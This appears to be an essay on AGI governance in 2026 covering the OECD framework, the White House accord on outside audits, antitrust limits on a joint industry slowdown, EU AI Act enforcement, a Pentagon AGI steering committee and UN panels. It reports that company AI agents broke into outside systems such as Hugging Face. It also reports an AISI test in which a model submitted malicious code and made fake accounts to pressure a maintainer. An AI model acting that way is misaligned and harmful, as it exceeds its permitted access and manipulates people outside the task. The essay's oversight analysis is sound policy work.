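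|---|---|---|
| Guiding values | AI Principles, adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024 | Decide which decisions people must keep, such as whether to train an AI's successor |
| Strategic intelligence | A monitor of AI incidents and an expert group on AI futures | Measure every quarter how much of the leading companies' research AI does |
| Stakeholder engagement | Public consultations and joint working groups | Ask office workers what help they would want after losing a job to AI, before parliament votes on it |
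| Agile regulation | Regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out products under temporary rules | Let one tax office use AI agents under supervision for six months before writing permanent rules |
| International cooperation | The Global Partnership on AI | Agree on one test, so that an announcement of AGI means the same thing in every country |

The OECD could not do most of these tasks itself. Measuring AI's share of research requires access to company records, and running a sandbox requires a regulator. Its influence comes from other bodies adopting its work. For example, the European Union, the United States and the United Nations all use its definition of an AI system in laws or guidance. A shared definition of AGI would be useful in the same way.

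Perset and colleagues draw mainly on the OECD's own experience and say many of the efforts they describe are still at an early stage. Their framework is a sensible way to sort these efforts, but they do not test whether countries that follow it are better prepared.

### What companies see, and what they show to others

A company knows how its unreleased models perform, what its staff worry about and how fast its research is going. It can also stop a training run the same day, which no government could easily do. Most of what companies have done to prepare for AGI in particular is to set thresholds for themselves.

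The people who receive the warnings also have reasons to ignore them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside assessor with enough access could have told the board or the public about the warnings.

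So far, assessors have mostly relied on companies to grant them access voluntarily. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic under such an arrangement, and Anthropic decided what readers of the assessment could see. An assessor that hopes to be invited back also has a reason to soften its criticism, even if it takes no payment.

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised something more regular when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

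1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

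The third layer is the most valuable, because six companies have now promised to allow outside assessment, which one company had previously allowed as a favour. But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

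Amodei's description is more accurate. An auditor could report a serious fault to a board that then does nothing. Before relying on these audits, a government should find out who picks the auditor, whether the auditor can test unreleased models, and whether it can publish its findings if the company objects. Even in the most thorough assessment so far, METR did not test Anthropic's unreleased models itself.

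### Whether companies may agree to slow down

American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, makes it risky for AI companies to slow down together.

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country and argue that a joint slowdown makes subscriptions less valuable.

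The plaintiffs object to collective restraint, which they call a "shortcut", but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

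The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies made an agreement. Four executives can publicly support the same idea without promising each other anything. Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which suggests he thought the important conversations had not happened yet. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin safety work.

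Companies' legal risk depends on what they do together. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint safety tests, shared information and pooled resources could reduce severe risks, but that fear of antitrust action may deter companies even from clearly beneficial cooperation. Customers lose nothing if two companies share a way to detect an AI agent that has escaped from a test, but an agreement not to train any model below a certain perplexity before 2028 would withhold a better product from them, even if the companies had good reasons for it.

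In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' views on whether such agreements need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) an advisory opinion, telling companies in advance how it views a plan. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts, so their views, though informed, may not represent the profession's.

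Several experts thought courts could handle safety cooperation under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Another objected that safety is not itself a benefit to competition, and that the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers* arguably prevents courts from accepting harm to competition in exchange for safety. In that 1978 case, engineers unsuccessfully defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings.

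This objection is convincing for an outright slowdown but much less so for joint testing. Guidance also has a limit, as the September lawsuit shows, because a letter from the Justice Department describes only what the department intends to do and would not stop subscribers from suing. Companies could therefore start joint tests now, with guidance, but a joint slowdown would be much safer legally if Congress authorised it or the government ordered it.

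Neither looks likely soon. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. But Trump has rejected calls for regulation, and his administration sees a broader exemption request as an attempt to build a barrier against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The lawyer Evan Miller is more optimistic about the law as it stands, and says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several routes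 already give companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

### What the European Commission can demand

Unlike an outside assessor, the European Commission can give companies orders. The EU's AI Act took effect in stages, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains that the Commission could investigate companies, order corrections and impose fines only from August 2, 2026. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, before the Commission had these powers.

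The law also gives the European Commission an early view of new models. According to the Commission, companies must tell it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. The Commission can demand documents and access to a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Commission can order independent evaluations, including of the source code, and ranks its powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over advanced AI. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can also require an evaluation before a model's release in the EU and fine a company for refusing to provide information.

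The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). That percentage equals about 11 days of sales. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in September 2026, so its maximum fine would be around $2 billion. A company that expected to earn more than the fine by releasing a model early could treat it as a business cost. The power to keep a model out of the European market is a stronger deterrent, because the company loses more sales the longer the restriction lasts.

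The first serious test of these powers concerns AI agents that broke into other companies' systems. In October the Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, since some think its research exemption covers such tests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By early December the Commission was still assessing their replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

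The dispute over the research exemption matters for AGI because a company may use its strongest model internally for months before selling it. In that time, the model could speed up research or escape from a test. If the exemption covers all of this internal use, the Commission can act only after the most important period has passed. The investigations should settle how early in a model's life the law applies, even if neither company pays a fine.

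The Act's strictest rules depend on systemic risk, so it can cover a model that might qualify as AGI without defining the term. However, its rules on some of AGI's uses will take effect late. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, legislators have postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. A labour ministry worried about AI in recruitment would have to wait for some of the rules it needs.

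China may also get broader rules. On November 3, 2026, its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. That presumably includes the period before release, over which the EU's authority is in dispute. But companies can't tell from the announcement what they would have to do as they approach AGI.

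### Public bodies that study AGI

Few laws explicitly order officials to prepare for AGI. One that does is U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual law on American defence policy. It required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee by April 1, 2026, led by the deputy secretary of defence and the second-highest military officer. The committee must:

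- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and controlling systems more advanced than today's, including AGI
- analyse forecasts of the technologies that could lead to AGI, over several time horizons
- assess how adversaries might pursue or use AGI, and how to defend against it
- plan how commanders would keep oversight of AI and be able to override it.

This is close to a full foresight programme, and the members are senior enough to act on the results. The law requires the unclassified part of their report to be public, but it does not define AGI.

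The committee has few resources for such a large task. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that the law gives it no staff or budget of its own. The law also requires only one meeting every three months, so the committee might meet just three or four times before its report is due on January 31, 2027. As of June 30, they had found no public sign that it had met or even existed. Senator Jim Banks had already pressed the Pentagon about the committee in March (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026).

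The committee has therefore published nothing that a planner could use, although its report is not yet late. The law also ends the committee's work on December 31, 2027. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027, so on their forecast the committee would dissolve just as its subject became urgent. If AGI comes in the 2040s, nobody will have updated the committee's report for more than a decade. Congress could fix both problems by making the committee permanent and requiring a short public update every six months.

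A related provision orders a Pentagon team to create a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess the department's major systems by January 2028. The provision counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and excludes systems still in research. Basumallik and colleagues object that the most powerful systems may have only a few users. An early AGI could easily have few users, since it might be expensive, secret or both.

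Congress can create such duties faster than the Pentagon can hire people to carry them out. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI, a job it took on in 2022, had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

Britain's AI Security Institute has produced more direct evidence, because it tests models itself. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario and published a result that a company might have withheld, which was that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent.

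The institute had run the original test with internet access on and some safeguards off. The institute says no harm resulted, but the incident shows that government testers also need rules for when to stop a test and whom to tell. A government that requires companies to report such incidents should require the same of its own staff.

### The case for a UN role

Most governments have no leading AI company to regulate and no large market to close, so they need some other way to influence AGI. In 2025 the expert panel led by Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project reported to the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of the Assembly's former presidents. Glenn summarises the case for UN action in the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). He argues that existing AI laws and UN resolutions do not address AGI, which could arrive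 within five to ten years. He wants the General Assembly to hold a session on AGI and discuss four proposals:

- a global observatory that tracks progress towards AGI and gives early warnings
- international best practices and certification for safe AGI
- a framework convention, a treaty that sets shared goals and leaves details to later agreements
- a study of whether a UN agency for AGI would be feasible.

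Glenn compares AGI to nuclear weapons. Many people once thought nuclear war was inevitable, but shared fear of an arms race led governments to make agreements. The comparison is encouraging but supports a smaller role for the UN than Glenn wants, because the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated many of the most important limits directly with each other. Inspectors can also count missiles more easily than they can find copies of a computer program. If Washington and Beijing turn their November promise of "joint guardrails" into an agreement, the UN might be most useful for giving other countries a way to join and see the evidence.

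A treaty would also take time. The UN's climate convention, the best-known framework convention, dates from 1992, and its first binding emissions targets took effect in 2005. A similar thirteen-year wait might be acceptable if AGI arrives in the 2040s, but it would be too late if AGI arrives in 2030. The observatory is the most practical of the four proposals because it could begin without a treaty. Its value would depend on the data it could get, so its founders should first ask national regulators which company data they are allowed to share.

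### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which could do part of an observatory's work. According to Minkara, the panel has 40 members with three-year terms and must report every year. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026) reports that the Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with China, Russia and European countries in favour and the United States and Paraguay against.

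The panel published its preliminary report on July 1, less than five months after its members took office. At the launch, the United Nations (2026) said the report's main warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities. The panel also raises the evidence dilemma, according to beSpacific's *UN*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

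Five months is fast for an international body, but a panel that reports annually will still struggle to keep up with events. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month the preliminary report came out, and the first comprehensive report is not due until 2027. The panel could publish short notes after major incidents, as long as it labels them provisional.

The panel cannot compel a company to share data or a government to follow its advice, and the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, voted against it. It can still be useful, because a finance minister in a small country cannot assess Anthropic's claims about its own research and may reasonably trust a group with members from every region more than a company or a rival government. IPS (2026) reports the panel's concern that countries without scientific evidence will be at a greater disadvantage. A trusted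 summary would reduce that disadvantage even if no government changed its laws.

### Who is left out

*How anticipatory governance can lead to AI policies*, an OECD article on the five elements of such governance, advises governments to involve people while they can still influence what happens next. Few of the arrangements for AGI meet this standard. Six companies and a president signed the White House accord. The Pentagon's steering committee consists almost entirely of defence officials and officers. The UN panel represents many more countries, but its members are experts, and it reserves no seats for people who might lose their jobs to AI.

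The subscribers' lawsuit is a rare case of ordinary users trying to affect the pace of AI development, but it covers only their interest in getting better products sooner. An office worker who has never paid for a chatbot has no part in the case, even though they could lose their job if progress is too fast.

Perset and colleagues divide engagement into informing people, consulting them and working with them. Informing people is much the easiest, and the OECD article cites its own publication as a blog post as an example. It is worthwhile, but it gives people no influence over a decision. There appears to be no well-documented case in which public participation changed a government's or company's decision about AGI. This fits Verma and Williams's earlier finding that public exercises on other new technologies were mostly one-off events.

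A labour ministry could give participants real influence by consulting them on a question it hasn't yet decided. Suppose its draft law pays office workers only if they can prove that AI caused their job loss. If 80,000 people lost their jobs to AI in a year and 30% couldn't prove it because their employers called the cuts a reorganisation, the law would leave 24,000 people without help. People who have been made redundant would probably notice this problem, which officials might overlook.

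The ministry could choose 60 people by lot, reserve half of the places for office workers, and pay all 60 for their time. It would publish the draft law before the panel met and reply to each of the panel's recommendations within 60 days, with reasons for any it rejected. Anyone could then compare the draft with the final law to see whether the panel had changed it.
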